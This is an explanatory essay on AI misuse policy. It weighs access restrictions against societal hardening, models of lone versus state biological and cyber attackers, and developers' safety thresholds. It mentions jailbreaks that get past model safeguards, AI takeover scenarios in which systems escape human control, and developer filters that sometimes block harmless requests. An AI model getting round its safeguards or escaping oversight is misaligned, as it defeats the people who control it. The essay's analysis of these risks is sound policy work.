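Toner argues that opponents of nonproliferation can't stop at showing that it would be draconian and ineffective, because the danger remains. She proposes that governments use the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this adaptation buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the people who run water plants and power grids, add the best AI flaw-finding tools to ordinary security software before attackers have equivalents, and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

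Much of the work of hardening society needs no advanced AI. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Toner mentions wastewater monitoring, which could reveal an outbreak, and how early the FBI detects plots. Where AI does help, she thinks distribution matters more than ability, because a chemical plant operator needs a finished product that works without an AI specialist.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising sooner that the capability is coming. Toner points to the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 she already thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

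Anthropic and the American government have since tried something like this for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected technology partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release. The Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had equivalent models. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* (2026), an executive order in June asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with certain models before release. The order also promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

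Access restrictions may give defenders very little time to prepare. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. A hospital may need longer than that to replace an old computer system.

### How much a head start is worth

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts this race into mathematics. A developer gives a model to chosen defenders, then publishes it after a delay of τ years. The defenders gain a real head start only if they finish installing their protection before the model becomes public and before a strong attacker has stolen, copied or otherwise replaced it. Commey assumes that each event has a constant chance per unit of time. Defenders finish at a rate μ, strong attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the average wait is one divided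 by the rate. The chance of a head start is then

$$\Pr(\text{head start}) = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, so a strong attacker waits just over a year on average. For a weak attacker who has to wait for publication, λ is close to zero. The table applies the formula to two invented deployment times.

| Average time to install protection | Strong attackers, one-year delay | Strong attackers, two-year delay | Weak attackers, one-year delay | Weak attackers, two-year delay |
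|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 64% | 68% | 86% | 98% |
| Two years | 26% | 33% | 39% | 63% |

Doubling the delay does little against strong attackers, who get the capability on their own in the meantime. It does much more against weak ones, especially when defenders are slow. Faster installation improves the odds more than a longer delay does against both kinds of attacker. Commey assumed the rates rather than measuring them, and the formula describes one typical installation, while the United States has thousands of infrastructure operators. The formula also doesn't account for protective measures that fail.

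### What Toner concedes

Toner values the current arrangement, in which companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents arrive months or years later. She also accepts targeted efforts to lengthen that lag, but she opposes making indefinite prevention the goal, particularly over periods longer than a couple of years.

She also accepts that adaptation may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances. Even a single threat could arrive too quickly if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* raises a related worry, that improvements made outside the model can widen access to dangerous capabilities and fall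 outside rules aimed at models.

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she calls it naive to take comfort in the prospect that AI will eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity. A disaffected teenager can use a newly released model much sooner than infrastructure operators can work through their old code. She therefore expects a dangerous transition, but not permanent danger.

Finally, Toner concedes that her argument covers only misuse, not AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control. Societies have long experience of adapting to tools that strengthen criminals, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. She is therefore open to strict measures aimed at the frontier, including chip controls and ways to verify agreements between the United States and China.

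Toner and many advocates of nonproliferation disagree less than their public arguments suggest. When she presses them, she has found, many are at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists, and would be satisfied with delaying open releases by a year or two. She thinks they talk about terrorists because takeover sounds far-fetched. As a result, their public case appears to call for permanent restrictions, which neither they nor she wants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are an exception, because they explicitly propose to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

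### Whether spread makes restriction useless

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, write that access controls stop working once models are widely available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall published weights. Both points are sound, but they concern what happens after a capability has spread and don't show that restriction achieved nothing before then.

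Commey offers a way to estimate what it achieves. If release would give an actor a capability worth *q*, and the actor would otherwise find a substitute at the rate λ, then release adds, on average, the following amount to what the actor has after *t* years:

$$\text{gain from release} = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Under Commey's assumed rates, a strong attacker gains only about 39% of the capability's full value from release over one year, because he would probably have obtained a substitute anyway. Ordinary defenders, whom Commey assumes to be slower at finding substitutes, gain about 50%, and an opportunistic attacker with hardly any other way to get the capability gains almost all of its value. Withholding a model therefore hinders the weakest attackers most, as the case for restrictions requires, but it can also hold back defenders more than it holds back states.

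Commey treats the rates as constant, but Toner's argument implies that the weak attacker's rate rises over time. It may stay near zero for a year and then jump on the day that any developer, in any country, publishes a good enough model. The most permissive capable developer therefore determines how long everyone else's restrictions work against this capability. After that day, the restrictions will still stop many careless or impulsive people, who will use the most convenient chatbot and give up when it refuses, but they will no longer stop a determined attacker.

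Righetti estimates that lone biological attackers would cause 12,000 additional deaths a year, so a complete restriction lasting two years would prevent up to 24,000. Hardening that halved attackers' operational success would prevent about 7,000 deaths a year and pass that total about three and a half years after the capability spread. These figures are only as reliable as his inputs, but the comparison explains how someone can think restriction is very valuable and still believe hardening matters more in the long run.

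Hardening society can also make it safe to lift access restrictions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a release by weighing the exposure it creates against society's capacity to absorb harm. By that standard, a model too dangerous to publish in an unprepared country could become acceptable after some years of preparation.

### When one success is too many

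Supporters of restriction reply that some attacks can't be allowed to happen even once. Banks learned to limit card fraud through many losses, each of them bearable, but societies can't learn to handle engineered epidemics that way if the first one kills millions. Hardening is also slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and that some damage may be irreversible if a threat goes unchecked even briefly.

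Kapoor and Narayanan base their case for hardening on the history of computer security, which partly supports it. Software companies responded to early internet worms with better operating systems, faster fixes and payments to people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more from these tools because they had deeper access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A similar period with biological weapons would be far worse.

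In biology, supporters of hardening would put defences earlier in the attack, by screening orders and tracking dangerous materials. Governments can do both now, without first having to learn from an outbreak. This answers part of the objection to hardening, but such checks have gaps, and an attacker needs to find only one.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, draws a different recommendation from the same trends as Toner. He warns that spreading hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could end governments' ability to restrain AI development at all. Because people may not recognise the point of no return when it comes, he wants governments to preserve that ability now, which he thinks they can do with relatively little sacrifice. Toner does not dispute his case for restraint at the frontier, but using the same powers to keep an old capability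 scarce for decades would require the growing intrusion she describes.

Advocates of hardening also argue that a restriction that eventually leaks only postpones the intolerable attack. Kapoor and Narayanan compare reliance on nonproliferation to a dam. One technical advance that made models much cheaper to train could break it, and the damage would be greater if society had done nothing else in the meantime. If hardening takes a decade, that is a reason to start at once and use whatever delay restrictions provide. Özcan and colleagues take a similar middle position, in which developers open a model only on credible evidence that they can manage its risks, while governments build up public preparedness.

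Hardening succeeds only if governments carry it out, which takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private operators. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on it underwhelming. They blame accumulated veto points and procedure, and regard extraordinary intervention as a tempting shortcut because a president can order it alone. These obstacles are also a reason for some restrictions, since a company can train its model to refuse a request without waiting for Congress to fund anything. For a rural hospital that has not yet received help, that refusal may be the main new protection.

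## The case that strong attackers are the main danger

Some biosecurity researchers think a lone attacker could not carry out the worst attacks, even with a capable model, because a biological catastrophe takes money, staff, laboratories and years of testing that only states and a few rich groups can provide. Advocates of restriction and advocates of hardening both worry about lone attackers, but if these researchers are right, a government that blocked all of them would prevent some deaths without stopping the worst attacks.

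The view that strong attackers are the main danger is older than today's AI. In the 2000s, when amateurs began to set up biology labs at home, security writers warned that ordinary people would soon create new organisms in their garages. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, an academic article from 2014, lists the idea that hobbyists would equip bioterrorists among the field's "myths". An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that states often needed years of experiments to learn how their biological weapons would behave, and that a terrorist group is unlikely to manage the same.

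### A chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modeled mathematically whether the many people with few resources pose a greater biological risk than the few with a great deal of power. In their model, an attacker must complete *N* steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event, and failing at any step ends the attempt. Each attacker has a power *x*, a single number that represents their overall resources.

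The model rests on two assumptions. One is that an attacker's chance of passing a step rises with power along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for weak attackers, climbs steeply around a certain level of power, and flattens out near 1. A common formula for such a curve is

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(g\,(x - x_0)\big)$$

Here *x₀* is the difficulty of the step, meaning the level of power at which an attacker has an even chance of passing it, and *g* sets how sharply the curve rises. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of passing all *N* is *p(x)ᴺ*.

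The other assumption is that power follows a power law, meaning that the number of attackers at a given level falls in proportion to *x* raised to a fixed negative power, *x⁻ᵅ*. If α is 2, attackers with ten times the power are a hundred times rarer. Multiplying the number of attackers by their chance of success gives the expected successes at each level of power:

$$S(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}\, p(x)^{N}$$

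Weak attackers are more numerous, but strong attackers are more likely to pass all *N* steps. Each extra step multiplies the strong attackers' advantage again, while the weak attackers' numerical advantage stays the same. If a strong attacker is twice as likely as a weak one to pass any single step, he is about a thousand times as likely to pass ten. Even if weak attackers are a hundred times as numerous, strong attackers would then be expected to account for more of the successes once an attack takes seven or more steps.

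Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that a powerful actor would probably be behind a biological event, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds.

### The same attackers with three steps and with ten

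An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the number of steps in the chain. Suppose there are 100,000 weak attackers, each with a 0.3 probability of passing each step, 1,000 middling attackers with a probability of 0.6, and ten strong attackers with a probability of 0.95. The table gives the expected number of successes if each attacker tries once.

| Steps in the chain | 100,000 weak (0.3 per step) | 1,000 middling (0.6 per step) | 10 strong (0.95 per step) |
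|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,700 | 216 | 9 |
| 6 | 73 | 47 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5 |

With ten steps, weak attackers make up 99% of the attackers but produce about 5% of the successes. With three steps, they produce 92% of the successes. The strong attackers' result hardly changes from row to row.

AI could shorten the chain by doing several steps' work at once, or make each step easier. Suppose the chain stays at ten steps and AI adds 0.2 to the weak and middling attackers' chance of success at each step. Expected successes rise from 0.6 to 98 among the weak and from 6 to 107 among the middling. The strong could never exceed ten successes, however good their tools, because there are only ten of them. So AI that eases or removes steps shifts risk toward the weaker attackers, and a person who accepts Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion today could reject it after a few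 years of progress in AI.

Allowing more attempts has a similar effect. If every attacker could try each of the ten steps three times, weak attackers would succeed about 1,500 times, middling ones about 500 times and strong ones ten times. An extortionist who fails to get into one hospital can try again the next day, but a failed biological experiment wastes weeks and may attract the police. The long chain of steps therefore protects better against biological attacks than against much of cybercrime.

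The example differs from a forecast in two more ways. It counts successes but ignores their size, so a strong attacker's release of something much worse counts the same as a weak attacker's minor one. It also assumes that every attacker tries. If fear of retaliation, or of infecting their own people, held back nine of the ten strong attackers, the group's expected successes over ten steps would fall from 6 to 0.6, level with the weak attackers'. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes most of the risk to non-state attackers, and its argument depends on states being unlikely to release such a weapon on purpose. Someone could therefore accept Sandberg and Nelson's model of who could succeed and still think that non-state attackers are the main danger, because states are unlikely to try.

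### One step far harder than the rest

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) makes a more sweeping case that strong attackers are the main danger, but it reverses the conclusion of Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper. Montague says they argued that weak actors, taken together, represent most of the danger. They actually found that the likely perpetrator is powerful, and that weak actors become the more likely perpetrators only when the chain is short. Montague's argument against the view he attributes to them leads him close to the one they published. The mistake doesn't undermine his own reasoning, but anyone who knows the 2020 paper only through Montague will think it argues that weak actors are the main danger.

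Montague adds that any agent that could cause a global catastrophe would have to spread across large areas by itself and be new to the people defending against it. Its makers would also have to go through the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning that every technology requires. He thinks spread matters more than lethality. Rabies kills nearly everyone who falls ill with it, yet COVID-19, which kills well under 1%, has killed far more people.

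Montague thinks the hardest step is finding out whether a new organism would spread in the real world. He thinks at least 99% of the answer lies in the environment, including the biology and behaviour of the hosts, rather than in the organism. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, while the human body it infects has about 27,000. He argues that no amount of intelligence could work out the answer from the organism's design, because the design doesn't contain the necessary information. He compares the problem to being asked to solve Y = X + 7 with nothing else to go on. He concludes that neither biotechnology nor AI makes this step easier, and that it is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

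A single very hard step can stop almost all weak attackers, even if AI helps them with the others. Suppose AI gave each of 100,000 weak attackers a 95% chance of passing each of nine steps out of ten. About 63,000 would get through all nine. If one in a million of those passed the tenth, the expected number of successes would be 0.06.

Montague infers that only a highly resourced attacker who intends harm could cause a global catastrophe. He excludes lone attackers and well-meaning scientists who have an accident. He therefore advises governments to put less weight on controlling what large numbers of people can obtain, which he considers damaging, and to use intelligence agencies to look for the large footprint that a serious weapons programme leaves.

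Montague's figure for the difficulty of testing is a theoretical estimate, and he offers the whole model as a substitute for data that don't exist. A reckless attacker might skip the testing, but Montague argues that an untested agent would either closely resemble a known one or most likely fail to spread, since most genetically altered organisms do badly in the wild. He concedes that people have very little experience designing whole organisms, which limits what anyone can infer from past failures.

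The argument is weaker for known diseases. Montague thinks that if smallpox returned, doctors would have vaccines and tests, and officials would recognise a global emergency from the first diagnoses, so they could probably contain it. Righetti's lone attacker uses a known virus, and Righetti expects the resulting epidemic to kill millions. The two can disagree about lone attackers partly because they are assessing different events. An epidemic of that size might fall short of Montague's threshold for a global catastrophe, but few governments would regard it as a lesser problem. Whether officials would contain it depends on how fast they acted, and we can't infer that from Montague's reasoning about laboratory work.

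### Lowering the floor and raising the ceiling

In the risk chain, AI makes steps easier. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates two effects that call for different responses. Some AI lowers the floor, the least skill and money a person needs to do harm. Other AI raises the ceiling, the most harm the best-equipped attacker could do. A lower floor increases expected harm by adding capable attackers and improving their chance of success, while a higher ceiling increases it by making each success more damaging.

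Sandbrink expects large language models mainly to reduce the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. He points to past programmes that failed for lack of it. The lead biologist of Aum Shinrikyo had a doctorate in virology and still misunderstood basic features of what he was making. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a food microbiologist who learned about biological weapons as he went along. Iraq's state programme had the right equipment but failed at one stage of production, probably because it lacked expertise. Sandbrink therefore thinks that an AI laboratory assistant would help individuals, groups and small states, and that only the most sophisticated state programmes would gain little.

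Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and seldom write down. Sandbrink leaves open whether instructions in words, even when tailored to the person's own laboratory, can replace enough of it. In 2023 he had little evidence from AI itself. In one exercise, students without a science background used chatbots for an hour and gathered worrying information about pandemic pathogens, but the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine.

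AI might also increase the number of attempts without helping anyone succeed. Al-Qaeda became interested in chemical and biological weapons after Aum's sarin attacks, but began serious work on anthrax only after American officials talked publicly about the risk of bioterrorism. A chatbot that makes a weapon look achievable could encourage people in the same way, particularly those with no laboratory experience, who underestimate how often experiments fail.

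Sandbrink expects biological design tools to increase the maximum harm an attacker could cause. Scientists use these AI systems, which are trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, to design new proteins. In 2023 the tools could handle only relatively simple functions, but Sandbrink thought they might eventually help sophisticated groups make pathogens much worse than any known. He also thought they might make biological weapons more predictable and easier to aim at a particular population. That would weaken one of the main reasons states avoid such weapons, the fear that a disease would spread back to their own people, and could make strong attackers more willing to use them.

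Access restrictions are easier to apply to language models than to design tools. A few rich companies build the leading language models, so it's feasible to control who uses them and for what, and Sandbrink calls for urgent action to do so. Academic groups and companies all over the world build design tools and mostly publish them for anyone to use. For these he recommends screening DNA orders, strengthening intelligence and law enforcement, trying to make biological weapons less attractive to states, and looking for controls specific to particular tools. Restricting chatbots therefore does little about design tools, the kind of AI that helps strong attackers most.

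Sandbrink worries most about a language model that could operate design tools on a user's behalf, which would increase the maximum possible harm and put it within reach of individuals. Montague denies that anyone can calculate an organism's spread from its design, and would reply that the user still doesn't know whether the design will spread. Sandbrink, however, expects AI to make some biological weapons more predictable. Whether the worst cases will remain limited to strong attackers depends largely on which of them is right about prediction.

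### Criticism of the lone virus terrorist

Hersman and Nelson, whose complaint about the AI companies Mauroni quotes, object both to the attacker the companies have in mind and to what the companies test. They argue that a pandemic virus is a poor stand-in for other weapons that could kill many people, because a chemical weapon, an explosive or a disease that doesn't spread takes different technical steps to make. A model could be safe on a virus test and unsafe on the rest, so they want separate tests for each. They also want AI companies and government agencies to work together, so that the companies learn about actual threats from states and groups and the agencies learn what the models can do.

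The criticism is a stronger objection to how companies measure danger than to restrictions themselves. A company could test for chemical weapons next month and train its model to refuse help with them, and the refusal would hinder a terrorist group as well as a lone attacker if the group depended on that model. But a trial that tests whether novices do better with AI can't show whether a trained team does. If trained teams are more likely to cause a catastrophe, a reassuring result about novices leaves out the larger source of risk.

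Mauroni himself doubts that AI changes much for either kind of attacker. He asks whether an angry loner with a school education could handle a lethal agent safely, spread it without being caught, and tell nobody beforehand, and why such a person wouldn't just buy a rifle. He cites the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who in 2005 listed five steps in a biological attack, from getting the right strain of a pathogen to dispersing it. Mauroni grants that a model without safeguards could help with the middle three but sees the first and last as big obstacles. On his account, AI eases the steps in the risk chain that weren't limiting anyone.

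Mauroni is equally sceptical about strong attackers. He doesn't see why Russia, China, Iran or North Korea would want an AI model to design a new disease, since a state with a biological weapons programme could use well-known ones, which might even conceal its role better. He also challenges the people who warn of apocalyptic groups to name one. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks strong attackers are the main danger, since a catastrophe needs somebody both able and willing to cause it. Mauroni mostly asks questions, though, and gives no estimates of his own. Sandbrink's point about control gives one possible answer, because being able to target a weapon might make a state want one it would otherwise reject.

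Governments that worry mainly about attacks by states need tools other than chatbot refusals. After a workshop in November 2023, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, published essays on discouraging states from developing and using biological weapons. The essays cover deterrence, shaping governments' intentions and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. These approaches aim to make states less willing to develop or use these weapons, because nobody expects to deprive a large state of the means to make them.

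### Whether blocking weak attackers would still matter

Even if Montague is right that only states and a few rich groups could cause a global catastrophe, keeping AI from everyone else may still be useful.

Weak attackers do a great deal of harm short of catastrophe, and in cybercrime it adds up because there are so many attacks. If ordinary criminals' use of AI added a tenth to the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimated, the extra cost would be $50 billion a year. A state cyberattack that did $1 trillion of damage once every fifty years would average $20 billion a year. These rates are invented, but they show that a defender who cares about total losses can't ignore criminals who extort hospitals just because they will never bring down a power grid.

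Biology is different because rare, enormous attacks would account for nearly all the deaths if casualties follow the pattern that researchers have found for terrorism and war. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses what it calls a naive model, based on a power law for deaths from biological and chemical terrorism. In that model, an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer, so attacks with more than 1,000 casualties are about 30 times less likely than attacks that kill a single person. If the pattern held up to attacks that killed 5 billion people, the average attack would kill about 70,000, and attacks with fewer than 10,000 deaths would contribute only about 100 of those.

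On these figures, stopping small biological attacks hardly reduces expected deaths. But the extrapolation goes far beyond anything that has happened, and no statistical pattern fitted to small attacks can show whether an attack on billions is possible. Montague's argument about spread is a reason to expect the pattern to stop holding well before that scale, at least for weak attackers.

A stronger reason to restrict weak attackers is that they may not stay weak. The premise describes who can cause a catastrophe with today's tools, and AI changes the tools. Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models how long a civilisation lasts once its technology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end it. Its two parameters are the lethality of the technology and the psychology of the people who live with it. Psychology matters because even a small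 rate of malice adds up across a large population. If a million people had such power, and three in a hundred million of them chose to use it each year, which is Righetti's rate for science graduates without AI, the chance of an attempt would be about 3% a year.

A restriction that keeps individuals from acquiring that power helps keep the premise true. Righetti's estimate that AI might make a lone-attacker epidemic several times more likely therefore supports restrictions even for people who think the present danger comes from states. But if AI can't get people past Montague's hardest step, a million people with excellent AI tutors will still fail to cause a global catastrophe, and restricting their access will protect only against smaller epidemics. Trials in which novices try to produce a known virus test the earlier steps, so their results can't show whether AI can get people past the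 hardest one.

Advocates of restriction and their critics both base arguments on defenders' limited attention. Hersman and Nelson's complaint rests partly on it, and Junaid Nabi, a RAND scientist whose article Mauroni also discusses, sees a similar problem in public spending. He thinks the United States treats natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem, and that money for pandemic preparedness crowds out money for watching unusual equipment purchases, monitoring orders of synthetic DNA and tracing an engineered disease back to its makers. AI companies also have few safety staff, and each novice trial takes time they could spend testing what a skilled team could do.

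But having fewer weak attackers also frees defenders' attention. Montague wants intelligence agencies to search for the few programmes large enough to matter. If 100,000 people were dabbling in biological weapons and investigators mistook 1% of them for serious programmes, they would have 1,000 false leads alongside ten real ones. Halving the number of dabblers would remove 500 of the false leads. Similarly, security staff at the hospital who spend their nights clearing up after extortionists are less likely to notice an intelligence service reading the minister's file. AI companies pay for refusals, so they cost the investigators nothing.

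The simple version of the argument, which divides attackers into harmless loners and dangerous states, has the most trouble with the middle tier. It leaves out groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which was rich, wanted mass death and had no population of its own to protect. In the invented example, middling attackers have as many successes as strong ones at ten steps, and more at six. If willingness to attack counts as well as capability, such groups could be more dangerous than states, even where states are far more capable.

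AI may also enlarge the middle tier. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes had trouble coordinating large teams and passing on knowledge while keeping the work secret. Secrecy is harder still for groups outside government, and he says this is why most non-state attempts came from tightly organised groups with a single ideology, such as religious cults. Looser movements without a central leadership have rarely tried. If AI could direct laboratory robots, a much smaller team could do the work, with fewer people to recruit, train and keep quiet.

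Restrictions designed to stop lone attackers would still affect such a group if it relied on the same model. A cult whose scientists lacked the necessary knowledge, as Aum's did, might ask a commercial chatbot for it. If the chatbot refused, the cult would have to spend more time and money looking elsewhere, where the police might notice it.

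## The case for giving each tier its own defence

Some people think defenders needn't choose which attacker matters most, because each tier has a different weak point. Most people who argue for restricting access, or for concentrating on states, start by making that choice. An attack takes both the ability and the wish to carry it out. The lone extortionist lacks ability and is too obscure to deter with threats, so developers keep the best models from him. A crime syndicate might steal a model it can't rent, so developers guard the weights. A state can build or copy whatever others refuse it, but it has an economy and cities to lose, so other governments threaten it with consequences. They also limit the advanced chips it can buy. Hardening is needed alongside all these defences, since a hospital needs offline copies of its data whoever gets in.

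On this view, a chatbot's refusals don't have to stop intelligence services, because other defences are meant to do that. But someone has to take responsibility for each tier, and some defences work only if the defender knows which tier an attacker belongs to.

### Deterring rivals and disarming terrorists

The best-known version of this division is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to influence the intentions of rival powers and limit the capabilities of "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

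For rival powers, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state close to building AI far more powerful than anyone else's could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. They also have the means, from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. Data centres are hard to protect, because building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike during construction. Since every state can expect sabotage, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position. To keep it stable, they suggest measures such as agreeing on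 what each step of escalation means and building data centres far from cities.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect threats to deter terrorists, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so they propose denying them access to dangerous AI instead. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, record every resale, and send inspectors to check that the chips are at their recorded locations. Chips could also estimate their own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in the wrong country. Developers would secure their models' weights, train the models to refuse harmful requests, and check who their customers are. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's abilities.

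The case for controlling chips rests on the finding that computing power correlates at over 95% with a model's scores on standard tests. Controlling chips is therefore a good way to limit access to frontier capabilities but, for the reasons Toner gives, a poor way to keep older ones scarce.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately propose securing model weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. Reaching that level of security could take years, and because a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, purging them would drive away people the companies depend on. They think it would be bad if a rival superpower stole a model, but that publishing the weights could be far worse, because terrorists would also get them and are much more likely than states to make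 biological weapons.

In this scheme, governments would use deterrence to stop a rival from racing to build dominant AI, which takes a huge and visible project. An intelligence service that wants a minister's medical file needs no such project and can use a model it has downloaded. Threatening to sabotage data centres would also do little to discourage a secret biological weapons programme. Against spying and such weapons programmes, governments still depend on older tools such as sanctions, treaties and the threat of retaliation.

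Export controls have a similar limit. They can slow a state that wants to train or run models on a large scale, but they don't remove a model it already has. They can also affect people other than the foreign states they usually target. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a web page archiving documentation on two Anthropic models, reports that access to both stopped on 12 June 2026 after the American government issued an export-control directive. If that is right, the directive also cut off Anthropic's own customers, at least for a time. By September the company was releasing a successor.

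### The attackers named in developers' rules

The large developers publish rules on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous enough, and several of these rules describe the attackers the developers have in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and a third for AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has a *Frontier Safety Framework*. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to say which attackers their security should withstand.

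| Rule | Attackers it covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (known weapons) | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training | Well-funded teams and states |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (novel weapons) | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | States that already employ leading specialists |
| Anthropic, automated research | Anyone, including users backed by top-tier states, and the company's own staff | Rivals bound by a credible safety regime, as possible thieves of weights |
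| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices making known weapons | Experts |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Experts making novel weapons, and anyone if the model can do the whole job | Experts making known weapons |
| OpenAI, cyber | No particular attacker, since the levels describe what the model can do | Skilled hackers whom the model helps without automating their work |
| Google DeepMind, biology and chemistry (2025) | Attackers with low to medium resources | Well-resourced groups and states |
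| EU Code of Practice, security | Outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and others the developer expects | States, unless the developer expects them |

The CB-1 threshold describes almost exactly the attacker in Righetti's model, a person with something like an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic recommends that every developer whose AI model reaches this threshold show that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. It asks for only modest protection against theft, covering "opportunistic" thieves.

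Anthropic changed its reasoning about thieves in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand at that level. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a reusable trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning holds if the thief keeps the model private, but a single employee who published it would give it to everyone, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues put ideologically motivated insiders near the top of their list.

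A model crosses CB-2, the threshold for stronger attackers, if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists, and could then design and release a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A 2025 version of the policy had a threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs". The current text describes the team by its money and staff, so a small state's programme could still qualify.

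In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. The company said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

The two statements about Mythos 5 are consistent, because a model can greatly help a capable team without replacing the specialist it lacks. But they expose a gap in the scheme, since the middle tier, where Aum Shinrikyo belongs, may gain a good deal before the rule written for it takes effect. Anthropic didn't wait for the threshold before adding new filters for cybersecurity and biological research to Fable 5, which shares its documentation with Mythos 5. It acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block harmless requests.

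OpenAI's rules on hacking have the same weakness. A model reaches the High level for cyber only if it automates attacks or the discovery of useful flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 revision, argues that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. Both companies therefore set a threshold at the point where a model replaces skilled people, although teams that already have skilled people can benefit sooner.

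The same post expresses only mild concern about misuse of models that stay on a company's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for the low tier, where thousands of clumsy fraudsters give early warning, but a patient intelligence service would try to avoid giving any.

OpenAI's levels also determine when safeguards must be ready: The Decoder reports that a system at the High level must have them before the company deploys it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, after rating earlier ones High. The next month it classed that model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on systemic risks, defines the cyber danger more broadly. It includes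 both lower barriers for malicious people and a greater impact from attacks, which Sandbrink calls the floor and the ceiling.

The thresholds in Anthropic's main safety policy don't mention cyberattacks. The policy deals with catastrophes on the scale of existential threats, and the company handles other misuse under its usage policy and through filters like those on Fable 5. Neither the extortionist nor the intelligence service in the hospital example would come under a threshold.

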